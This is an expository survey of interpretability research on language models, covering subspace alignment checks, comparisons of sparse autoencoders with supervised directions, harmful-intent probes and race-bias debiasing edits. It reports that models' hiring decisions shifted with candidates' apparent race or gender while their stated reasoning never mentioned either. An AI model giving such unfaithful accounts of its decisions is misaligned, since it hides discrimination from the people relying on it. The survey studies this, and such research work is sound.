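By the theorem's reasoning, an algorithm that copies the first object should perfectly fit the network that Sutter and colleagues trained on the equality task. When they used reversible networks as the map, however, the fit stayed at about 50%. The activations did contain the information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activation. When they trained the map on 1,000 pairs, it scored over 99% on those pairs. With 1.28 million training pairs, it scored no more than 55% even on the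 pairs it had seen. The map could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one, so a large and varied training set limits this kind of overfitting.

How well testing on new inputs guards against such alignments depends on how new the inputs are. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from sentences that the map had not seen in training, but the names in them also occurred in the training set. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, a reversible network still scored 100%, and an orthogonal map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned which activation makes the model output each name in the training set, which would explain why it worked on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with other names.

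Changing the names separated a trained model from an untrained one even with a nonlinear map, which suggests that the dilemma is less severe in practice than in theory. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one task and one size of model. It also leaves out the trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task and would be a harder test.

Untrained models remain a useful control with nonlinear maps. If a map scores 100% on random weights, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence about what the model has learned. Swapping a random subspace of the trained model measures how often a swap of that size changes the output by chance. A third check applies the learned subspace, unchanged, to another task. This limits overfitting because a lookup table for one set of inputs should be useless for another.

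### The checks in practice

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used several of these checks, citing the vacuity theorem as their reason. They studied how language models keep apart what is true in different contexts. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and the last sentence mentions the cup again without a colour. Other prompts replace the painting with a belief, a dream, the past or a hypothetical. In three models with about three billion parameters each, they used DAS to look for a subspace that controls which of the two colours the model gives.

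They restricted themselves to linear subspaces with few dimensions, and measured success on prompts that they had not used in training. In one run on Qwen2.5-3B, the swaps produced the colour from the painting at these rates:

| Subspace | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.58 |
| Difference between the two contexts' averages | 0.58 |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 0.88 |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 0.97 |
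| DAS, 4 dimensions | 1.00 |

Comparison with the first row shows that the second is not a partial success. In this experiment, almost any direction carries over enough of the colour to change the answer more than half the time, so only the margin above 0.58 is evidence for a particular subspace.

For the transfer test, Steele and colleagues trained a subspace on one type of context and applied it unchanged to the others. A subspace trained on hypotheticals, for example, had to work on beliefs and on statements about the past. They measured the result with an index:

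(success on other types − success of a random subspace) / (success on the same type − success of a random subspace)

An index of 0 means that the learned subspace transfers no better than a random one, and 1 means that it works as well on the other types as on its own. The threshold for a shared mechanism was set in advance at 0.7. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. Fixing the threshold beforehand makes these results more credible, but two of the three models only just passed, and some of their individual runs fell below it. The results are strong evidence that the subspace is more than a fit to one kind of prompt, but weaker evidence that all the contexts share a single mechanism, especially as subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

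In their last and perhaps most informative check, they gave the model a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, while red and brown ones go to Ben. If the model had one variable for the object's colour, changing it should change both the reported colour and the chosen person. In Qwen, intervening on the subspace trained on the reported colour always changed the report but never the choice of person. Intervening on a second subspace, trained on the person, always changed that choice but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. Testing the report alone would therefore have given a perfect score to an incorrect algorithm with a single colour variable.

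The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the subspace for the reported colour also changed the person in 49% of cases. Pythia could not apply the rule, so the test could not be run on it. Steele and colleagues do not list an untrained model among their safeguards against the vacuity theorem, but a linear map with so few dimensions leaves much less room for the kind of lookup table that the theorem relies on. Parasite features are harder to rule out. If every type of prompt has both a direction that distinguishes the contexts and a direction that steers the answer, a false link between them could transfer between types just as well as a real one.

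## Benchmark comparisons with sparse autoencoder features

When researchers know in advance which concept they are looking for, they can learn a subspace for it, as in DAS, or pick a feature from an existing SAE dictionary. Since 2024, several benchmarks have scored both approaches on the same tasks. The learned subspaces have usually scored higher, though in some tests much of the gap came from how researchers chose the SAE feature.

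An early comparison used the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a supervised feature dictionary from labels for the names and their positions, and used it as a standard for judging SAEs. The SAEs learned interpretable features, but these gave less control over the model's answer than the supervised features did. SAEs trained on IOI sentences did better than those trained on general text.

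### Changing a city's continent but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 500 examples of each. For a city, the attributes are its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

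Suppose a method proposes a feature for the continent. The base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". After the feature's value from the source replaces its value in the base, the model should answer "Asia". If the base is instead "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". The score for an attribute averages the two requirements:

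Disentangle = ½(Cause + Iso)

Cause is the share of swaps that change the attribute to the source's value when they should. Iso is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. Making no swap gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, for a score of 0.5. Swapping all of the model's information about the city gives roughly the reverse and also scores about 0.5, so only the margin above 0.5 is evidence that a method has separated the attributes. A perfect score may be impossible, because a model may not store a city's country and continent separately.

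Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that also trains on swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, which penalises a subspace for carrying other attributes. They also trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from Llama 2 7B, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. SAE features and principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them) have no labels. So Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute, with a penalty on using many features, and swapped the features it gave enough weight.

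Every method was tested on entities or prompts that it had not seen in training, and multi-task DAS scored best. The SAE also had a disadvantage unrelated to the attributes. It reconstructs activations imperfectly, so encoding and decoding an activation changes it even when no feature is swapped, whereas a rotation adds no reconstruction error.

### The same labels for every method

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes the city task in a broader benchmark. In its causal-variable track, researchers receive an algorithm and must find the part of a language model that represents one of the algorithm's variables. Most of the scores are interchange intervention accuracies.

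One of the other tasks is multiple choice. A typical question states that a box is brown, asks what colour it is, and lists four colours next to letters. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. If the right option is fourth in the base and second in the source, replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model give the letter of the second option in the base. The source can use different letters, so copying the source's letter would fail. A third task is adding two-digit numbers, and the variable is the carry. Replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

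Mueller and colleagues trained masks to decide which features to swap, using features from published SAEs, principal components, and individual neurons. The masks and DAS all learned from interventions with known correct outcomes. Unlike the masks, which could only choose from a fixed list, DAS could also learn new directions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer, as percentages.

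| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Language | 70 | 64 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Position of the right option | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Carry | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |

DAS leads by a wide margin for the position of the correct option, but beats neurons by only three points for the continent. DAS scored 64% for the country, not far above the 50% that a method would get by changing nothing, so even DAS separated that attribute poorly.

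DAS did not always beat the other methods. In Gemma 2 2B, at the best layer for the letter of the right option, swapping the whole activation worked every time and DAS worked 97% of the time. A subspace can improve little on the whole activation at a layer where a token encodes almost nothing except the answer. For the carry in Gemma, every method performed at chance. On IOI, where Mueller and colleagues report no SAE result, the measure was squared error in predicting how strongly GPT-2 prefers one name over the other. DAS barely beat neurons for the position of the repeated name (2.20 against 2.22) but was clearly better for the name's identity (2.08 against 2.35).

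Mueller and colleagues regard DAS as an upper reference point because it is the only method in the track that learns its directions from the variable being scored. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative about SAEs. Neither set of directions was fitted to the task, and the masks over both received the same supervision. The SAE offered many more features to choose from than there were neurons, but it did worse on all five variables in the table.

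For the position of the correct option, swapping selected SAE features scored lower than swapping the whole activation. The mask can select every feature, which would be the same as swapping the whole activation if the SAE reconstructed it perfectly. Either the SAE lost some of the relevant information, or training did not find the best mask.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used more varied concepts and tested whether a direction can detect a concept in text and make a model write about it. For each test, it took 500 concept descriptions from the published labels of GemmaScope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. The SAE therefore supposedly had a feature for every concept on the list.

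For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 passages that expressed it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses as negative examples. The test set also contained harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense. For the concept of river banks, such a passage might be about a bank that lends money. Each method scored the passages, and Wu and colleagues measured how often a passage with the concept scored higher than one without it. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

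To steer the model, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answered ordinary instructions. GPT-4o mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

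Several of the methods learn one direction per concept from the labelled passages. The simplest is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a direction w for both tasks. Its detection score for an activation h is w·h, or 0 if that is negative. During training, the method multiplies w by the average of the highest detection scores in the passage, adds the result to every activation, and adjusts w to make the model more likely to produce the positive examples. The comparison also includes LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small additions to its weights. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma models.

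| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

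The SAE trailed the difference in means at detection mostly because its features were chosen by their published labels. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training passages to choose the feature that best detected the concept, the SAE closed about 90% of the gap. The dictionary usually contained a good detector under a different label. But the test was easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. High scores are therefore weak evidence that any of the methods had found an abstract concept instead of a few characteristic words.

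Choosing a better detector slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe, which was trained on labels, was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. This is a known problem with probes, which can detect information that the model does not use. ReFT-r1, which was trained to change the output, beat the SAE in 82% of comparisons on individual concepts. It was close to prompting on the smaller model but well behind on the larger one.

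Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the poor SAE results partly reflect the published feature labels, which language models had written. These labels often described individual tokens and missed more abstract concepts.

### The 2026 reply

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that better labels make SAEs much more competitive. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored every pair of feature and tag with a version of the F1 score:

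F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where both the feature and the tag indicate the topic, FP is the number where only the feature does, and FN is the number where only the tag does. The factor c depends on how common the tag is, which makes scores for rare and common tags comparable. With the paper's settings, a false positive for a tag that appears on 1% of posts counts about ten times as much as a false negative. This weighting favours features that are active only when a topic is prominent.

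Jørgensen and Hansen excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little apparent influence on the output, and kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and scored the answers as in AxBench. When they turned up a feature for alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer a 2 for the concept, a 2 for following the instruction and a 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5.

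On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it reached 0.60 and 0.58 on the same model. Prompting still did better, but the gap almost disappeared when the judge considered only whether the answer included the concept, which suggests that the new labels describe the features' effects correctly. The method also worked at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it, but not on Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well.

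The improvement does not seem to come from sparser dictionaries, since denser SAEs steered about as well. Jørgensen and Hansen also say they depart from AxBench by choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen one for each concept.

More importantly, the two studies chose concepts and features in a different order. Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then measured how well each method could steer towards them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched the whole dictionary and kept only the concepts that had a well-matched feature. Their result shows that some features in an SAE steer well towards nameable concepts, but there may be no such feature for the particular concept a user needs. The difference in order would also explain why choosing features with labelled data helped in their experiment but not in AxBench.

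The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because LoRA's score came from different concepts. Prompting improved on the new concepts too, probably because the tags are simpler than the old labels, and LoRA might have improved as well. The title's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is therefore plausible for selected concepts, but testing it would require steering towards the same concepts with every method. The reply shows that AxBench underestimated what the features could do, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed a large labelled dataset to show this, so their method no longer has the advantage of working without labels.

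### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

A dictionary could still be useful if its features generalise better. A sparse probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less able than an ordinary linear probe to fit accidental differences between its positive and negative examples.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in early 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful and harmless requests, some of them disguised. They disguised harmful requests by adding jailbreaks, text designed to get round the model's safeguards. They made harmless requests look harmful by, for instance, asking the model only to count the words in a harmful text. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

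The linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they were noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Some of the loss occurs before anyone selects features. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE must have discarded relevant information. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a more basic failure when they tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, of which the SAEs recovered only 9%. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs had recovered most features in their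 own artificial data, so the result must depend heavily on how researchers build the data and train the SAEs.

The SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its training data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, so the SAEs probably helped the linear probe generalise better.

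Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on many datasets, including under conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but on average they did worse than logistic regression under each condition. A researcher could in principle use SAE probes only where they help, so the paper also tested a procedure for selecting among several methods. Adding SAE probes to the available methods brought no consistent improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental differences in datasets without an SAE, by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

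*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline, although one of their earlier posts had been more positive. Smith and colleagues cited these negative results, along with their own, when they decided to make SAE research a lower priority without abandoning it.

### Is the comparison fair?

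The supervised methods train on labels for the concept being tested, while an SAE learns thousands of features before anyone has chosen a concept. This favours the supervised methods, but it does not explain all the results. In MIB, neurons beat SAE features even though the masks for both were trained on the same labels. In AxBench, labels removed most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection but none of it in steering.

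Cost also matters in deciding whether a comparison is fair. To get a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with ReFT-r1, a team would spend about $0.008 at AxBench's prices on generating 144 labelled passages. Wu and colleagues also built directions for 16,000 concepts, and at that rate all the passages would cost about $130.

GemmaScope used roughly 6.3 × 10²² operations, more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 175,000 hours, which would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2 per hour. This amount would pay for labelled passages for at least 26 million concepts.

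These figures exaggerate the difference. GemmaScope covers many layers of several models, so a single dictionary costs far less, and anyone can download one for free. The $0.008 also excludes the cost of training the direction. The team would still need to find the right feature in the dictionary, though, and AxBench's results suggest using labelled examples for that too. For a single concept in a model without a published SAE, the supervised method is much cheaper. An SAE becomes more attractive if many people reuse it, or if nobody yet knows which concepts to look for.

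The labels in AxBench were easy to produce because a language model can write about a concept such as a bridge. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind results, thinks much of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no available data isolates the concept. If an accidental cue accompanies the intended one in every example, a probe may learn either, and its accuracy on those examples does not reveal which. Someone who inspects separate SAE features might be able to remove the one for the accidental cue. Another commenter doubted that such cases would be common in practice, given enough effort to create better data.

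Marks also objected to treating the harmful-intent experiment as a test of whether SAEs break activations down correctly. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not give sparse probes an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few sensible concepts does not necessarily generalise better. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers behind the experiment, replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but such a large one suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

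A third possibility is that the model's concept differs slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE feature could then represent what the model treats as harmful and still score lower than a probe fitted to the dataset's definition. One reader of the DeepMind post suggested avoiding this problem by using both methods to predict whether the model will refuse a request, which tests them against the model's behaviour instead of a human label.

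## Racial bias in admissions and hiring decisions

Subspace methods need labelled examples, which are easy to make for attributes that a person's name can suggest, such as race. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) used DAS to look for a representation of race in two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, and then tried to stop the models from basing decisions on race.

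### The same applicant under four names

In one task, the model decides whether a university should admit an applicant. The prompt gives the applicant's name, the university, a grade average between 1.0 and 4.0, and the number of campus clubs and strong recommendation letters. In the other task, the model decides whether to offer an applicant a job, given the applicant's name, experience, degree and referrals. Nguyen and Tan drew every value at random, so race was unrelated to qualifications. The prompts do not mention race, but names such as Connor, Lakesha, Diego and Haruto suggest it. Each of four groups had 100 names.

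Gemma admitted White applicants at a rate 26% higher than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired Asian applicants at a rate 60% higher than White applicants. In one test sample, for example, LLaMA hired 83% of the Asian applicants and 50% of the White ones. Nguyen and Tan deliberately looked for prompts that produced different decisions by race, so the figures do not show how biased the models usually are. With other wordings, a model might accept everyone, reject everyone or show no bias.

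Nguyen and Tan's main measure, BiasScore, compares a model's decisions on the same qualifications when the name comes from each of four groups. It takes the standard deviation of the four answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), averages it over all profiles and multiplies by 100. A profile scores 0 if the answers agree, about 43 if one differs, and 50 if they split evenly. Gemma's score of 13.5 on admissions means that the name changed the decision for 27 to 31% of profiles. A model that rejects everyone also scores 0, so they also tracked the acceptance rate.

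Asking the models to be fair did not help. Adding a sentence that told Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its BiasScore from 13.5 to 19.6 in admissions and from 8.6 to 20.3 in hiring. When the sentence said it was "very important" that such characteristics not influence the decision, Gemma rejected every job applicant. LLaMA instead accepted almost everyone in most cases. The failure of these instructions may be partly a weakness of small models. Gemma's admissions prompt already called for great selectivity and produced a 1% acceptance rate, so the model may have been close to rejecting everyone anyway.

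### Training the race subspace

Nguyen and Tan took the expected answers from the language model itself instead of writing down an algorithm for DAS to test. For each pair of profiles, they put the source's name into the base prompt, left the qualifications unchanged, and recorded the model's answer. They then used DAS to find a subspace that would produce the same answer when swapped between the two original prompts.

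In one pair, Gemma rejects the base applicant, Gustavo, who has a 3.69 grade average, seven clubs and three recommendation letters. The source applicant, Mei, has a 1.73 average, two clubs and no letters. Gemma accepts an applicant with Gustavo's qualifications and Mei's name, so the swap should change "No" to "Yes". A subspace that also carried Mei's weak qualifications would probably leave the answer at "No".

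The best match was at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs reached 85% for admissions (layer 10 of 18) and 84% for hiring (layer 12). LLaMA reached at most 74%. Testing on new pairs was essential because Gemma's subspace could have overfit the training pairs. It had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so specifying it takes about 774,000 numbers, and there were only 2,000 training pairs for admissions.

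Calling this a "race subspace" goes somewhat beyond what the test can establish. Training uses no race labels and rewards a subspace for transferring whatever effect a name has on the answer. That effect could include gender, since each list mixes men's and women's names, or the subspace could simply encode whether a name counts for or against the applicant. Geiger, Wu and colleagues searched within their entailment subspace for a narrower variable, but Nguyen and Tan did not run a comparable test.

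### Averaging or deleting

Once they had the subspace, Nguyen and Tan tried two ways to remove its influence. If P projects onto the subspace and h̄ is the average activation over a batch of applicants of all races, the two edits are

averaging: h_new = h − P(h − h̄)  
deleting: h_new = h − Ph

Suppose the subspace is a single direction in which two applicants have values 8 and 12. Averaging gives both 10, a typical value, while deleting gives both 0, which may never otherwise reach the later layers. Both edits remove all differences between applicants within the subspace. The table shows how each edit affected Gemma's decisions.

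| Task and edit | BiasScore | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.8 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Admissions, deleting | 2.6 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Hiring, no edit | 8.6 | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.3 | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
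| Hiring, deleting | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging reduced the bias by 57% in admissions and 37% in hiring. Deleting worked better in admissions but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant in both tasks. Averaging and deleting differ only by Ph̄, which is the same for every applicant, so the rejections in hiring must come from losing this constant, not from losing information about race.

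With LLaMA, averaging reduced the bias in admissions by about a third, but White applicants went from the lowest acceptance rate to the highest. In hiring, averaging made the bias worse, raising the acceptance rate for White applicants from 50% to 84.5% and lowering the rate for Asian applicants from 83% to about 20%.

If names had affected the decision only through the subspace, averaging would have made the groups equal. But the edit changes a single token at a single layer, and later layers can still get information about the name from earlier tokens through attention. In a control experiment on Gemma that fits this explanation, Nguyen and Tan gave every applicant the same average activation at that token, and the BiasScore for admissions was still 11.9.

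### Changing the task or the prompt

Nguyen and Tan next took a subspace learned in one setting and used it for averaging in another. The two settings differed in the task, the layout of the profile (running text or a bulleted list), or whether the prompt stated the applicant's race. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Learned on | Applied to | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance rate |
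|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Hiring | Admissions | 11.9 | 8.3 | 0 points |
| Running text | Bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Bulleted list | Running text | 10.9 | 6.4 | +2 points |
| Names only | Race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |
| Race stated | Names only | 12.0 | 4.4 | +12 points |

The subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring decisions, but deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced it too, from 7.3 to 4.0. The method failed when the format changed to a bulleted list, where Gemma's acceptance rate fell from about 41% of applicants to about 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, intervening on the subspace reduced the bias sharply, but averaging the whole activation worked almost as well, so little of the reduction is specific to the subspace.

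Stating the applicant's race also changed the bias. Gemma had favoured White names, but when race was stated it admitted only 19% of White applicants, compared with 57 to 71% of the other groups. A subspace that represents how names affect the decision should not be expected to handle both cases.

The subspace from bulleted lists works on running text, but not vice versa. The reason is unclear, and Nguyen and Tan call the result puzzling. No transfer worked for LLaMA. The tests do not appear to cover unfamiliar names, since all the profiles used the same lists of names.

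Other methods have had similar trouble with transfer. In *Breaking Down Bias* (2025), removing selected neurons brought racial bias close to zero when the test context matched the one used to select them. However, removing neurons selected on financial decisions reduced bias in commercial transactions by only about 40%. Shan and Mueller (2026) removed SAE features from Gemma 2 9B and also concluded that bias depends on task-specific mechanisms. Removing features with a large effect on the output reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, but removing features selected the same way increased bias about education.

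### Real résumés and company descriptions

Two months after Nguyen and Tan, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, reported an edit that transferred much better. They gave larger models real IT résumés, changing only the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With little other context, these instructions kept the differences between groups close to zero. The bias returned when Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

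This bias is the opposite of Gemma 2B's and seems more typical of current models. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, with candidates' demographics stated outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and women 13% more often than men. The paper also compared ten of these models with their versions from before that training, and found that the training had made both advantages about five times as large.

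Karvonen and Marks did not use DAS. They took one direction for race and one for gender from a separate set of short, artificial decision prompts. If r₊ and r₋ are the average activations for two groups, such as White and Black, and σ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate, then

u = (r₊ − r₋)/σ, rescaled to length 1  
b = ½(u·r₊ + u·r₋)  
h_new = h − (u·h − b)u

The edit moves every activation along u to the midpoint between the two groups. Karvonen and Marks applied it at every token and layer, for race and gender together. Dividing by σ makes u depend on the network's own coordinates, so this version is not strictly basis-free, but the division helped preserve the general abilities of the Gemma 3 models. Those models could not give valid answers when Karvonen and Marks instead set the component along u to zero, much as deleting the subspace had ruined Gemma 2B's hiring decisions.

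The table gives results for prompts with Meta's company description, averaged over the four instructions. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Acceptance rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 points | 0.5 points | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 points | 0.2 points | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 points | 0.5 points | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
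| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 points | 0.6 points | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was usually under 1% and always below 2.5% across all their tests. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages. For Gemma 3 12B, the gender gap after the edit was 5.4 points in favour of women under one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men under another. Some of this is probably noise, since each condition used only about 110 résumés.

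The edit also changed how strict some models were. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain them. Gemma 3 12B accepted about 48% of White and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and its acceptance rate afterward was 67%, higher than either group's old rate. Mistral's new rate was slightly below both groups' old rates. In the simpler prompts, where there was little bias to remove, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

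In the most demanding transfer test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly White ones, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges by up to 7.6 points on average, and using the directions learned from the artificial prompts reduced the gap to about 2 points or less. A college can also signal prestige or region, but using a direction for race probably wouldn't remove a preference based only on those.

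### Why one edit transferred better

The simplest explanation is that Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer, which left the name available elsewhere, while Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer. The size of the edit probably matters too. Editing two directions disturbs much less unrelated information than editing 500 dimensions, and computing a difference between averages leaves less room for overfitting than optimizing hundreds of thousands of parameters.

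The two methods may also have found different things. DAS searched the last token, where the model prepares its answer, for whatever would change a particular decision. The differences between averages came from all the tokens in a varied set of prompts, so they are more likely to represent the attribute itself than its effect on one decision.

These results don't show that DAS is the worse method for this purpose, because the studies also differed in model size, prompts and the direction of the original bias, and neither ran both methods on the same model. Karvonen and Marks themselves suggest that DAS might work well. Applying a small DAS subspace at every layer, or a difference between averages only at the last token, would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of where it is applied.

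### A known attribute and a measurable outcome

Both studies had unusually favourable conditions because the researchers knew which attribute the models should ignore, could produce any number of matched pairs by changing a name, and could measure success by comparing decisions on the same qualifications. They had to compare decisions because the models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Requiring models to explain their decisions also does not reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested this requirement with 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that bias decreased in some models and increased in others.

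Equal acceptance rates can also hide differences inside a model. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found directions related to expertise that change hiring rates when researchers strengthen or weaken them. The signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even where the decisions did not directly show this.

Both edits would leave an unmeasured bias in place. Wang and colleagues found that instruction-trained models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, and that the training had made this penalty worse. Neutralising race and gender gives no reason to expect the penalty to disappear, and Karvonen and Marks state that they did not examine disability.

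## Judging from the inside whether an answer is correct

Nguyen and Tan could measure bias because they knew that changing a name should not change a decision. Often, though, nobody has checked a model's answer, and it would be useful to judge from the activations whether it is likely to be correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that causal variables can help, especially on unfamiliar inputs. A 2026 ICML workshop study, *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, found a subspace that controlled models' judgements about arithmetic but did not represent whether the arithmetic was right.

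### Did the answer come from the expected variable?

Huang and colleagues start with a task that Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually gets right, an algorithm for it from earlier research, and a subspace where DAS has located one of the algorithm's variables. They assume a consistently correct model must be using some systematic method. An answer to a new question is therefore less trustworthy if it does not depend on the same variable.

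Their first predictor, counterfactual simulation, checks this with swaps. It takes the variable's value from the new question and inserts it into k old questions that the model answered correctly. For each one, the algorithm predicts what the answer should become if the variable has the value implied by the model's new answer. The score is the share of swaps that match:

score = (number of swaps that give the predicted answer) / k

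Suppose the prompt lists two cities in Suriname with their country, then asks for the country of Kyoto. If the model outputs "Japan", inserting the country subspace from "Kyoto" into an old question about Lyon should change the answer to that question from "France" to "Japan". If the model instead outputs "Suriname", repeating the country in the examples, the swap may still produce "Japan". That does not match the model's original answer, so the method predicts an error without being told where Kyoto is.

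In the IOI task, the variable is a position. If the model outputs the second name in the new sentence, the swap should make it output the second name in the old sentence too. The price task has two variables, one for each bound, which Huang and colleagues check separately.

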